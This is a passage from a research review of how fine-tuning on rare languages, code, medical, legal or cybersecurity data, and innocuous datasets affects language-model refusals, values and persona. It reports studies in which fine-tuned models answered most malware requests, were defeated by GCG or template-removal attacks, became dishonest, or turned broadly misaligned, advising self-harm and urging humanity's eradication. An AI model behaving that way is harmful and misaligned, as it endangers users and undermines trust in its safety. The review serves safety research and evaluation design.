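The ToxiGen and ImplicitHate scores measure how likely a model is to produce benign sentences rather than harmful ones, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A model with no preference should score about 50%, yet even the original safety-trained models scored 9%. The scores may therefore depend heavily on which sentences are easier to predict in translation. They could rise because the model has learned more Sinhala, even if it is no more likely to refuse a request for a bomb recipe.

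TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. After training on raw text with its original vocabulary, Llama scored 0% on this test in Amharic and Tamil and 94% in Sinhala. Differences that large are unlikely to reflect truthfulness.

Better evidence would come from giving the same harmful requests to the original model, the model trained on raw text and the merged model, in both English and the new language. The English test matters because the original model may already refuse few harmful requests in the new language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that three models tested across 23 languages refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. Poor fluency can also make a model look safe, as *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African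 Languages* (2026) reports of an untuned model in Hausa. Continued pretraining is meant to improve fluency, so it could remove that appearance of safety.

### Llama-2 and Traditional Chinese

An older experiment shows how a change in the language of a model's answers can look like a loss of safety. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They used a classifier to measure how often the model produced toxic text, and separately tested which language it used when prompted in Chinese.

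| Version of Llama-2-7B | Output in Chinese | Toxic, Chinese prompts | Toxic, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.5% | 24.80% | 20.30% |
| Original chat model | 1.0% | 0.22% | 0.03% |
| Chat model, LoRA | 28.9% | 0.79% | 0.03% |
| Chat model, attention layers frozen | 58.5% | 3.15% | 0.04% |
| Chat model, full training | 83.5% | 5.74% | 0.05% |
| Chat model, LoRA at ten times the learning rate | 90.9% | 7.97% | 0.07% |

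Full training raised the share of toxic responses to Chinese prompts from 0.22% to 5.74%, while the English figure barely changed. But the original model had answered almost every Chinese prompt in English, so its low score is weak evidence of how safely it wrote Chinese. Some of the increase may come from the switch in language. Li and Lee also noticed that models more inclined to write in Chinese produced more toxic output.

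LoRA did not prevent the problem. At the lower learning rate, it caused little toxicity, but the model also wrote much less Chinese. At the higher rate, the model produced more toxic text than it did after full training.

Some of the chat model's safety training evidently survived, since even the most toxic version in the table was much less toxic than the base model. Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages, so the experiment can't show how adapting the model to a low-resource language would affect its safety. A toxicity test mostly detects offensive language, so it could miss a polite answer to a dangerous request.

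Huang and colleagues found evidence that the order of the steps matters when they trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the output averaged 0.11 when they trained the chat model directly and 0.07 when they trained the base model and then added the chat vector. One possible reason is that the base model had no chat training for the raw text to undo. In the later ElChat experiments, however, adding the chat vector did not consistently give better ToxiGen results than training the chat model directly.

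### A later study with English safety tests

The ElChat team, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, returned to the problem in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025). They trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat models on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. Each language is at least 840 times rarer than English in Common Crawl, which supplies most of OLMo 2's pretraining text.

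The paper concludes that merging and chat vectors, the repairs used in the earlier work, largely fail to prevent forgetting. Its new method uses 500 examples from the model's original instruction data to find the weights that matter most for existing skills, then freezes half of each weight matrix during training. Scores on English chat and instruction tests fell by about a third with ordinary full training and by 5% to 6% with the new method. The new method also beat the other adaptation methods on a set of English safety tests.

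These results are more relevant to refusals than ElChat's, but they cover only English and none of the five new languages.

### Regional models in Indonesia

Several developers have adapted general models for a particular region, and outside researchers can compare these regional models with the originals. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on prompts about general dangers and about Indonesian sensitivities such as religion, ethnicity and separatism. GPT-4o judged the answers.

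The Southeast Asian model Sailor2-8B was the least safe, with 36.7% unsafe answers on the main test set. SahabatAI, an Indonesian model built on Gemma-2-9B, gave 19.3% unsafe answers, compared with 5.2% for Google's chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The gap was similar in everyday Indonesian, at 19.8% against 4.8%. SahabatAI did worse in Javanese (26.6%) and Sundanese (34.8%), but Gemma was not tested in those languages.

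Whether SEA-LION, a third regional model, looks more or less safe depends on which model it is compared with. It gave 13.3% unsafe answers, more than Gemma-2-9B but fewer than Llama-3.1-8B (24.4%). There are SEA-LION models built on each, and the paper is inconsistent about which one was tested. Its results table lists a 9-billion-parameter version, but a footnote names an 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama.

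Azmi and colleagues then trained Sailor2 for one epoch on 2,014 harmful prompts paired with safe answers, all in formal Indonesian. Unsafe answers fell sharply, even in language varieties that were not in the safety data:

| Test language | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2% | 7.0% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8% | 5.8% |
| Javanese | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Sundanese | 35.6% | 9.0% |

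This is encouraging for teams that can't afford to write safety data in every local language. Scores on six Indonesian ability tests barely changed. But the training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar requests. GPT-4o wrote the safe training answers and also judged the results. The test did not check for over-refusal.

The result also makes it less likely that Sailor2 was unsafe simply because it had learned Indonesian. The extra training eliminated most of its unsafe answers without erasing its knowledge of the language. A lack of suitable safety data is a more plausible explanation.

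### SEA-LION and its base models

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result when it compares regional and general models. The benchmark mainly tests guards in seven Southeast Asian languages, but the team also used it to test chat models. The table shows the share of safe answers in those languages for each general model and the SEA-LION model based on it.

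| General model → SEA-LION model | General prompts | Requests for culturally harmful content | Cultural prompts by native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B → version 3, 9B | 91.8% → 90.1% | 76.4% → 83.8% | 72.1% → 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B → version 3, 70B | 83.6% → 94.2% | 83.0% → 90.8% | 70.9% → 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B → version 4, 27B | 95.2% → 94.3% | 88.8% → 87.4% | 84.7% → 83.8% |

Tasawong and colleagues conclude that SEA-LION models are safer than their base models on cultural prompts. Both version 3 models were safer, by 7 to 10 points, but the version 4 model was about a point less safe. Gemma-3-27B judged the cultural answers in these languages, including its own, so a difference as small as one point may come from the judge. Some of the researchers work at AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION.

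SahabatAI and the 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION are both versions of Gemma-2-9B that their developers trained further on Southeast Asian languages. SahabatAI was less safe than Google's chat model on Indonesian prompts, while SEA-LION was safer than Google's model on cultural prompts from across the region. The tests differ, so we can't rank the two models against each other, but the results don't fit a simple rule that learning a regional language makes a model less safe.

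### What would isolate the language

A comparison between a regional model and its general counterpart can't isolate the effect of the language, because the regional developer also chooses new text, new instruction data and its own training settings. The developer may even start from the base model, which hasn't had Google's or Meta's safety training, so the adaptation can't have eroded that training. The difference in safety then partly reflects how much effort each company put into safety training.

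A fairer test would use the same controlled design as for fine-tuning, with one copy of a chat model trained on Hausa web text and another on the same amount of French. The team could leave out vocabulary expansion at first, since instruction-following fell even without it. They would test each copy before and after merging.

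## Judging a fine-tune on code or a specialist field

A team that fine-tunes a model on Racket programs or pathology reports can usually test it in English, where judges tend to be most reliable and the answers need no translation. This avoids one of the main difficulties with rare human languages. The team still has to separate the effect of rarity from the effects of the subject, the task and the amount of training. Fine-tuning on ordinary code can remove most of a model's refusals to write harmful programs, while the effects of medical, legal and financial data vary from model to model. None of these findings come from comparing rare data with common data of the same kind.

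### Ordinary code and French translation

For *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B on four harmless datasets of 1,000 items each. One contained scientific papers to summarize, and another contained GitHub code in Python, C++, Java and PHP. The other two contained French text to translate into English, and stock-market posts and headlines to classify by sentiment. The team gave each model 205 harmful prompts, about 50 for each kind of task. GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators at least 92% of the time.

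The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

| Training data | Writing text | Writing code | Translating | Classifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 39.2% | 29.4% | 80.4% |
| Summaries | 0% | 33.3% | 43.1% | 69.1% |
| Code | 4% | 90.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
| French to English | 0% | 25.5% | 98% | 91% |
| Classification | 0% | 37.3% | 68.6% | 87.3% |

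After training on code, the model answered 90.2% of harmful coding requests, such as requests for malware, up from 39.2%. The test had only 51 coding prompts, so each one changes the rate by about two percentage points. But the 95% intervals are roughly 27% to 53% before training and 79% to 96% after, so chance in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the rise. The drops of 2 to 14 points after training on the other datasets are much weaker evidence of a change.

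The code-trained model answered 4% of requests for harmful text, so a team that used only a standard set of such requests might have missed the damage and concluded that its coding model was still safe. Tests of a model fine-tuned on code should therefore include harmful coding requests too.

The rise in harmful translation, from 29.4% to 98% after training on French, is probably less dangerous than it sounds. Some of the prompts asked the model to translate abusive French posts, and the judge counted any answer as a success for the attacker. Translating an insult into English is much less dangerous than providing working ransomware, and a content moderator might have a good reason to request the translation. GPT-4o-mini translated 91.8% of these texts before any fine-tuning. The result does show that Llama stopped refusing a kind of request it had often refused before.

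Jan and colleagues also fine-tuned three older open models. Harmful coding requests give the clearest comparison across all six:

| Starting model | Before | After code | After French to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 48% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 90.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.8% | 92.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 56.8% | 72.5% | 41.1% |
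| Phi-3-mini | 10% | 92% | 18% |

Code training raised the rate in every model, though Gemini's rise amounts to about four prompts. Some of the variation may come from batch size. The team used batches of two examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 16 for the two commercial models, and Qi and colleagues had found that smaller batches generally do more damage. The companies may also add safeguards during fine-tuning, as Fraser and colleagues suspected of OpenAI.

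Python and Java are among the most widely used programming languages, and French is one of the best-resourced human languages, so rarity can't explain these results. If a model fine-tuned on Racket began writing malware on request, fine-tuning it on Python might have had the same effect.

The results don't establish that code is inherently worse than other data. The four datasets had equal numbers of items, but a program file is usually much longer than a headline, so the code models were probably trained on more tokens. The datasets also differed in format.

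### How to test a rare programming language

No published study appears to have tested whether fine-tuning on a little-used programming language weakens refusals more than fine-tuning on a common one. The experiment would be fairly cheap to run and would avoid many of the translation problems that affected the Irish data.

A team could collect several thousand harmless programming tasks, each with an English instruction and a solution in both Python and Racket. It would run both solutions through the same checks and discard the pair if either failed. It should also check for security flaws, since training on insecure code can cause misbehavior well outside programming, a problem that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines. These flaws may be more common in machine-written Racket. The team would then fine-tune one copy of the starting model on the Python solutions and another on the Racket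 solutions.

A third copy could train on an invented language, produced by a script that rewrites every Python program with new keywords and a different layout. The programs would do exactly the same things in a syntax new to the model, so different tasks or mistranslated solutions could not explain any extra loss of safety in this copy.

The amount of training is harder to match. Models often split unfamiliar code into more tokens, so the same programs may involve more training in Racket than in Python. The team should save each copy at regular intervals and compare the copies in two ways:

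- **After equal numbers of tokens.** If the Racket copy is less safe at this point, rare code does more damage for the same amount of training.
- **At equal training loss**, which is the average error in predicting the solutions. The Racket copy will probably need more training to reach the same loss. If it is less safe only in this comparison, the likely cause is the extra training needed to learn Racket.

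Training loss is an imperfect measure, because some parts of a program, such as Racket's many closing parentheses, are easy to predict. The team should therefore also check that the copies solve similar shares of new tasks.

Each copy and the starting model would then receive the same harmful requests for Python programs, Racket programs and ordinary text. As with rare human languages, refusals need a separate label from failed answers, which here are programs that don't run. The judge in *Multitask Mayhem* counted incomplete malicious code as an answer, which is reasonable for measuring refusals but poor for measuring danger.

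The training should also be mild enough to leave room for a difference, ideally with the Python copy complying about 50% of the time. The number of prompts needed to distinguish that rate from 60%, with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of success, is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.5(1-0.5)+0.6(1-0.6)\right]}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 385$$

This assumes that the two copies' answers to a prompt are unrelated. If both copies tended to answer the same prompts, the team would need fewer, but still far more than the 51 that Jan and colleagues used. It would also need several training seeds.

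### Medical models in control of a robot

Medical models are easier to study because developers have released many of them. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot, including 14 medical models paired with general-purpose counterparts.

Each model received a description of a patient room and a list of 11 robot skills, followed by one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, push a patient out of bed or give a patient someone else's medication. The model either refused or wrote a plan for the robot. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

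On average, the medical models violated the principles 3.4 percentage points less often than their counterparts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). Seven of the 14 medical models did better than their counterparts, including the UltraMedical models, which are built on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM, the Aloe models and the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma did worse.

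UltraMedical and Meditron3 both include models built on Llama 3.1, but their safety results went in opposite directions, so medical subject matter doesn't determine whether a model becomes less safe. The developers' choice of training examples and methods probably matters more.

The average may also hide some erosion. The 17 Llama models in the study, which included medical versions, had a mean violation rate of 80.7%, and none was below 60%. Many of the general models therefore had little safety behavior to lose in this setting.

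As with the regional language models, it is also unclear whether every medical developer started from the safety-trained version of the general model.

### Other tests of medical models

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical ethics through multi-turn conversations in Japanese, found that two II-Medical models scored lower on safety than the general Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model lost more, so its size did not protect it. Some of the decline could come from weaker Japanese, and an English version of the test would help check this.

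*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base model on every safety measure. The measures covered problems such as contradictions in clinical information and demographic bias. Such failures could harm patients, but they aren't evidence that the model refuses fewer harmful requests.

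*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 general and specialist models against professional codes of conduct in medicine, law and finance. Strong general models met basic expectations, but specialist models often failed. That is a useful warning to anyone choosing a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of specialist training, because a strong general model may also be larger, newer or better safety-trained than a specialist one.

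A specialist model can pass a simple safety test and still be vulnerable to attack. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical version of Llama-2-7b-Chat, which refused all 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the chat template and manipulated how the model chose its words, it complied with 18.4%. GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that defeats refusals when added to a prompt, succeeded 31% of the time. These figures alone don't show that medical training caused the weakness. The original chat model might also fail under attack, so a team should run the same attacks on both models.

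General safety tests also contain few profession-specific requests, so Chhabra and colleagues built sets of 201 harmful legal prompts and 142 harmful financial ones. A team that fine-tunes a legal model could add requests about hiding assets from a court, for example, because fine-tuning may have made the model much better at answering them.

### Medicine, law and finance under similar settings

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of specialist fields. Paramkusham fine-tuned the same small chat models on healthcare, law and finance. The healthcare data contained 9,502 questions from medical exams and research abstracts. The legal data came from court cases and contracts, and the financial data combined questions and answers with sentiment labels. Paramkusham limited the legal and financial sets to 15,000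 examples each and ran three seeds for every combination.

The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that each model did not refuse, averaged over the seeds.

| Starting model | Before | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

The rate rose in all six cases, by an average of 3.8 points. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests before training, so training could not lower its refusal rate.

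Gentle training doesn't seem to explain the small rises in compliance. Paramkusham's runs lasted three epochs and matched the strong setting in Hawkins and colleagues' earlier study, by that study's measure of training strength. Hawkins and colleagues found that compliance in the same Llama model rose by 3.9 points after one epoch on ordinary English examples. Paramkusham's rises for that model were between 1.7 and 4.8 points. The tests and datasets differ too much for a precise comparison, but these results show no sign that specialist text did unusual damage.

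Gemma's 10.3-point rise after healthcare training is the only large one, and some of it may not be harmful compliance. The scorer counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of 24 standard phrases near the beginning, and otherwise as a successful attack. Much of the healthcare data consisted of questions to be answered with a multiple-choice option or with "yes," "no" or "maybe." A model that had learned to give short answers might reply to a harmful request with something brief and useless, which the scorer would count as a successful attack.

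The small effect of the legal data may also have a technical cause. Paramkusham limited each training example to 512 tokens, and court cases and contracts are often longer. If the limit cut off the ends of long examples, the model may have trained on the legal text but not on many of the answers.

#### A false collapse

A scoring error inflated the compliance rates in the first version of Paramkusham's paper. It reported that Llama 3.2 1B complied with 70.2% of harmful requests after training on legal data, up from 13.0%. The scorer missed refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" with a straight apostrophe, while the model often wrote a curly one. Once Paramkusham treated the two apostrophes as the same character, the rates fell to 10.2% and 8.5%.

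Repeating the training with three seeds did not expose the mistake. The runs gave incorrect rates of 84.0%, 49.0% and 77.5%, all far above the starting rate. Using several seeds, which can show whether a result is due to chance in training, can't reveal an error that affects every run. Reading a few dozen of the supposedly harmful answers would have quickly revealed the mistake. The revised paper still contains a second conclusion with the old figures, so readers could easily quote the false collapse as a finding.

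#### The missing comparison

Paramkusham compared the specialist fields of medicine, law and finance with one another but did not train a copy on ordinary text, so the results can't show whether specialist data does more damage than ordinary text. These three fields also may not be rare for the models, since much has been published online about all of them.

A team can roughly estimate how unfamiliar its data is by measuring the starting model's perplexity on it. A fair test of rarity would keep the format fixed and change the subject. For example, the team could train one copy of the model on four-option questions about common illnesses and another on four-option questions of the same length about an obscure metabolic disorder. Neither set would cover drugs of abuse, poisons or other topics that models learn to refuse. If the copy trained on the obscure questions lost more refusals across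 several seeds, rarity would be a plausible cause.

### Cybersecurity data

That last condition is hard to meet in cybersecurity. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) introduced a dataset of 54,928 instruction-response pairs that deliberately includes malicious content, and used it to compare the security of seven models before and after fine-tuning. A follow-up by ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, describes its training data as "pseudo-malicious."

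Fine-tuning data about cyberattacks has legitimate uses. Network defenders need to understand how malware works, and a model that refuses to discuss phishing can't help staff recognize it. But a request to explain an attack in order to train staff can look almost identical to a request from an attacker. Fine-tuning on many answers to such requests may directly teach a model to answer what it previously refused.

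The cybersecurity studies can't separate an effect of rarity from the effect of training on material close to harm. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, ten openly harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If a model becomes less safe after training on tens of thousands of examples about malware and phishing, the subject matter is an obvious explanation, whether or not the model had seen much similar text before.

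Separating the two would take four copies of the same model, trained on equal amounts of data:

| | Far from harm | Close to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Setting up a home router | How well-known phishing scams work |
| **Rare** | Maintaining an obsolete industrial controller | How attackers exploited that controller |

Comparing the two copies in the "far from harm" column would measure the effect of rarity, and comparing the two in each row would measure the effect of a subject close to harm. Using only the exploit data for the industrial controller would mix the two effects. A team working on toxicology or explosives chemistry would face the same problem.

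## Checking for changes in values and persona

A fine-tuned model that refuses every request for malware might still express different political views than before, flatter its users or answer as if it lived in another century. Refusal tests don't measure these changes. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that was used to train a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, and turned out to make it more dishonest.

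Fine-tuning on harmless data can change a model's values and persona, sometimes with only a few dozen examples. In the best-controlled experiments, the direction of the change depends on what the training answers imply about the kind of person who would give them. There is little evidence that the rarity of the data matters by itself, but nobody appears to have tested this in a low-resource language.

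### Ask open questions unrelated to the training data

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) define a persona in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* as a consistent pattern of behavior that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" (excessively agreeable). They measure it as the share of a model's answers that show the pattern. To find out whether fine-tuning has changed a model's persona, a team can ask the same open questions of the starting model, the fine-tuned model and a copy of the starting model fine-tuned on ordinary data. "What year is it?" is a good question for a model trained on gardening advice, because that training shouldn't affect the answer.

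Because the starting model may already show the pattern occasionally, Ye and colleagues count an effect only if the fine-tuned model's score is above the 95% interval for the starting model. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) collected 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They sampled ten answers to each open question and scored coherence separately, so that rambling didn't count as a change in values. They also left out questions on the subject of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall score often misbehaved in different ways, which is a good reason to report each behavior separately.

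The test questions should vary in how far they are from the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured the distance between test and training prompts by comparing the starting model's internal activations on them. Across 12 settings, models trained on bad data misbehaved more on prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehavior. A team that asks only questions far from the training data may miss a change that users will encounter every day.

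Reading the training data cannot replace this test. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that had side effects, each with about 150 examples. When machine-learning researchers read a sample and tried to pick out a behavior that the data caused, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86%. An automated search selected these datasets for their surprising effects, so their number does not show how often ordinary data has side effects.

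Someone also needs to read the answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on several harmless datasets seemed to make Qwen3-4B broadly misaligned under the usual scoring method. Manual reading showed that the method had wrongly counted several types of response as misaligned.

### Old bird names and a 19th-century persona

In the best-known example of a persona change from harmless data, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples for three epochs (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, December 2025). In each example, the user asked for a bird species and the answer was a 19th-century name that people no longer use.

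When asked about other subjects, the resulting model often behaved as if it were the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The team repeated some of its experiments on open models, so this kind of effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1.

Place names had a similar effect. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, it behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained only to match numbers with cities, such as 91 with "Danzig," that then expressed German nationalism without being prompted to. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and it gave partisan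 pro-Israel answers to political questions.

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result as a choice among personas. Let $D$ be the training data, $M$ the usual modern assistant, $H$ a persona that is in the 19th century on every subject, and $B$ a persona that is in the 19th century only when someone asks about birds. Then

$$P(D\mid H)\approx P(D\mid B)\gg P(D\mid M)$$

A modern assistant would occasionally give an archaic name but would almost never give 208 in a row. If it were a tenth as likely as a 19th-century speaker to give each answer, the whole dataset would be $10^{208}$ times less probable under $M$ than under $H$. Training therefore moves the model away from $M$. The data can't decide between $H$ and $B$, because both fit it equally well, so the outcome depends on which persona was more available to the model beforehand:

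$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}\approx\frac{P(H)}{P(B)}$$

Pretraining text includes many speakers from the 19th century and presumably none who sound Victorian only when discussing birds, so $H$ is the simpler and more familiar persona. A short LoRA run also changes the model little, which favors a persona it can already represent. The persona selection model, a broader theory, rests on a similar assumption. As *Whether, Not Which* (2026) summarizes it, a model learns a large range of personas in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant.

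Betley and colleagues say their account explains results after the fact but can't predict what a new dataset will do. Their best support for the role of simplicity comes from earlier work on harmful medical advice, in which a model that misbehaved only on medical questions needed larger weight changes than a broadly misbehaving one to fit the data equally well. Nobody had yet made that measurement for bird names.

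### Economics answers and political views

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, used training data that a company might plausibly choose, unlike old bird names. Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. All the answers were factually defensible, and the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

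The team trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each version and tested each one on subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and vacation planning. A judge model placed every answer on a political scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the starting model on subjects outside the training data, including results for three smaller datasets that imitate ordinary business uses. Negative numbers indicate a shift to the right.

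| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| Practical finance questions, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| Practical finance questions, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

The economics models' answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Judges from three other providers produced almost the same pattern. The size of the effect is less certain. On OpinionsQA, an outside set of survey questions that needs no judge, the partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. In Gemma-3 12B, the average shift on the original scale was −0.04 after right-leaning training, about a fifth of the shift in GPT-4.1,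 and +0.09 after left-leaning training, about half of the shift in GPT-4.1.

Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts, many of them leading, to draw out hard-right views. The average extremity score, again from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after right-leaning economics training. On their conference poster, they report that this model produced extreme outputs 28% of the time. If that figure comes from the same test, it is an average score, not the share of answers that were extreme.

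The copy trained on the balanced answers also moved, ending up to the right of the starting model. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that even balanced economics has right-leaning associations. GPT-4.1 may instead have leaned left to begin with, in which case almost any training on detached academic prose would have moved it toward the center. Either way, the balanced copy is a better baseline than the starting model for measuring the effect of the political slant. Compared with that baseline, the right-leaning data had a smaller effect than the table suggests, and the left-leaning data had a larger one.

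A before-and-after test can badly mislead without a second copy of the model, trained on different data, for comparison. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favorite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Both copies changed their answers to several of nine political questions. The starting model had rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, but both copies sometimes rated theirs at 1.

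But the two copies changed in much the same way, with no clear shift left or right. Someone who had trained only the Southern copy could have attributed its conservative answers to Southern culture. When Terry asked the models to explain their ratings, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." Terry suggests that the models may simply have become less coherent or learned to state opinions, which the starting model usually declined to do.

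Ordinary task data can also change political scores. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) fine-tuned models on eight datasets for classification, conversation, question answering and summarization, and found that this significantly changed the models' scores on two political questionnaires. Prompt wording also affected the scores, so a team should ask each question in several ways.

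### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

People often discuss these results together with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to misbehavior on unrelated subjects. Domingues and colleagues recount that a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

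In every example of that training data, the assistant does something wrong by handing over insecure code without a warning, so the result isn't evidence about harmless data, rare or common. In their own experiments, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no broad misbehavior.

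These controls used one training seed and fairly mild training. By Hawkins and colleagues' rough measure, the training strength was close to the lower of their two settings. Stronger training on the same harmless answers might have had a larger effect.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model that becomes broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trace the misalignment to "misaligned persona" features, patterns in the model's activations that bad training data strengthens. A "toxic persona" feature has an especially strong influence. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that fine-tuning erodes the earlier safety training and lets the pretrained model's behavior return. In one example, the pretrained and misaligned models gave similarly high probabilities to an answer about wanting to kill people,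 while the safety-trained model gave it a low probability. But Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment even in models that had no safety training, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that a misaligned model has become worse at keeping different characters apart. They test this by asking models to play various characters and fill in a questionnaire on moral values. If so, a damaged model should become inconsistent, whereas a model that has adopted a 19th-century persona should be fairly consistent about the date. Terry's sports models look more like the damaged model.

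### Rarity or an implied author

Archaic bird names are rare, and they also suggest an author from another century. The bird experiment alone can't show whether the rarity or the implied author caused the change, but several other results make the implied author the more likely cause.

The two economics datasets share the same 200 questions and differ mainly in the slant of the answers, but they pushed the model in opposite directions. Rarity can't explain this difference, because economics is a common subject and neither slant is obscure. Rarity might still affect how far a model moves.

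*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes an even closer comparison for insecure code. Two datasets contained the same code, but in one the user explained that it was for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Only training on the version without an explanation caused broad misalignment. The code was equally unusual in both datasets, but only the unexplained version implied a careless or malicious assistant.

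Tone can carry the same kind of information. Graham and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety, and another on the same answers rewritten in the style of a wellness magazine. Training on the plain answers did not make the model more credulous. After training on the rewritten answers, its score for pushing back on dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The broader measure of credulity is harder to trust here, because it rose more on the control questions (0.27) than on science questions (0.24). The judge may have been reacting partly to the wellness tone.

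Some persona changes require no training. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B with harmless facts from Hitler's biography, written as questions and answers. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The weights had not changed, so this can't have been forgetting. The model was evidently inferring the speaker's identity from the combined facts.

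Prompting doesn't reproduce every effect of fine-tuning, however. When Graham and colleagues gave the starting model five of their right-leaning economics examples in a prompt, its answers on economics shifted almost as much as after training, but its answers on most other subjects moved little. Examples of insecure code in a prompt did not cause broad misalignment. Putting a few training examples in a prompt is a quick way to preview what fine-tuning might do, but finding no problem this way doesn't show that the data is safe.

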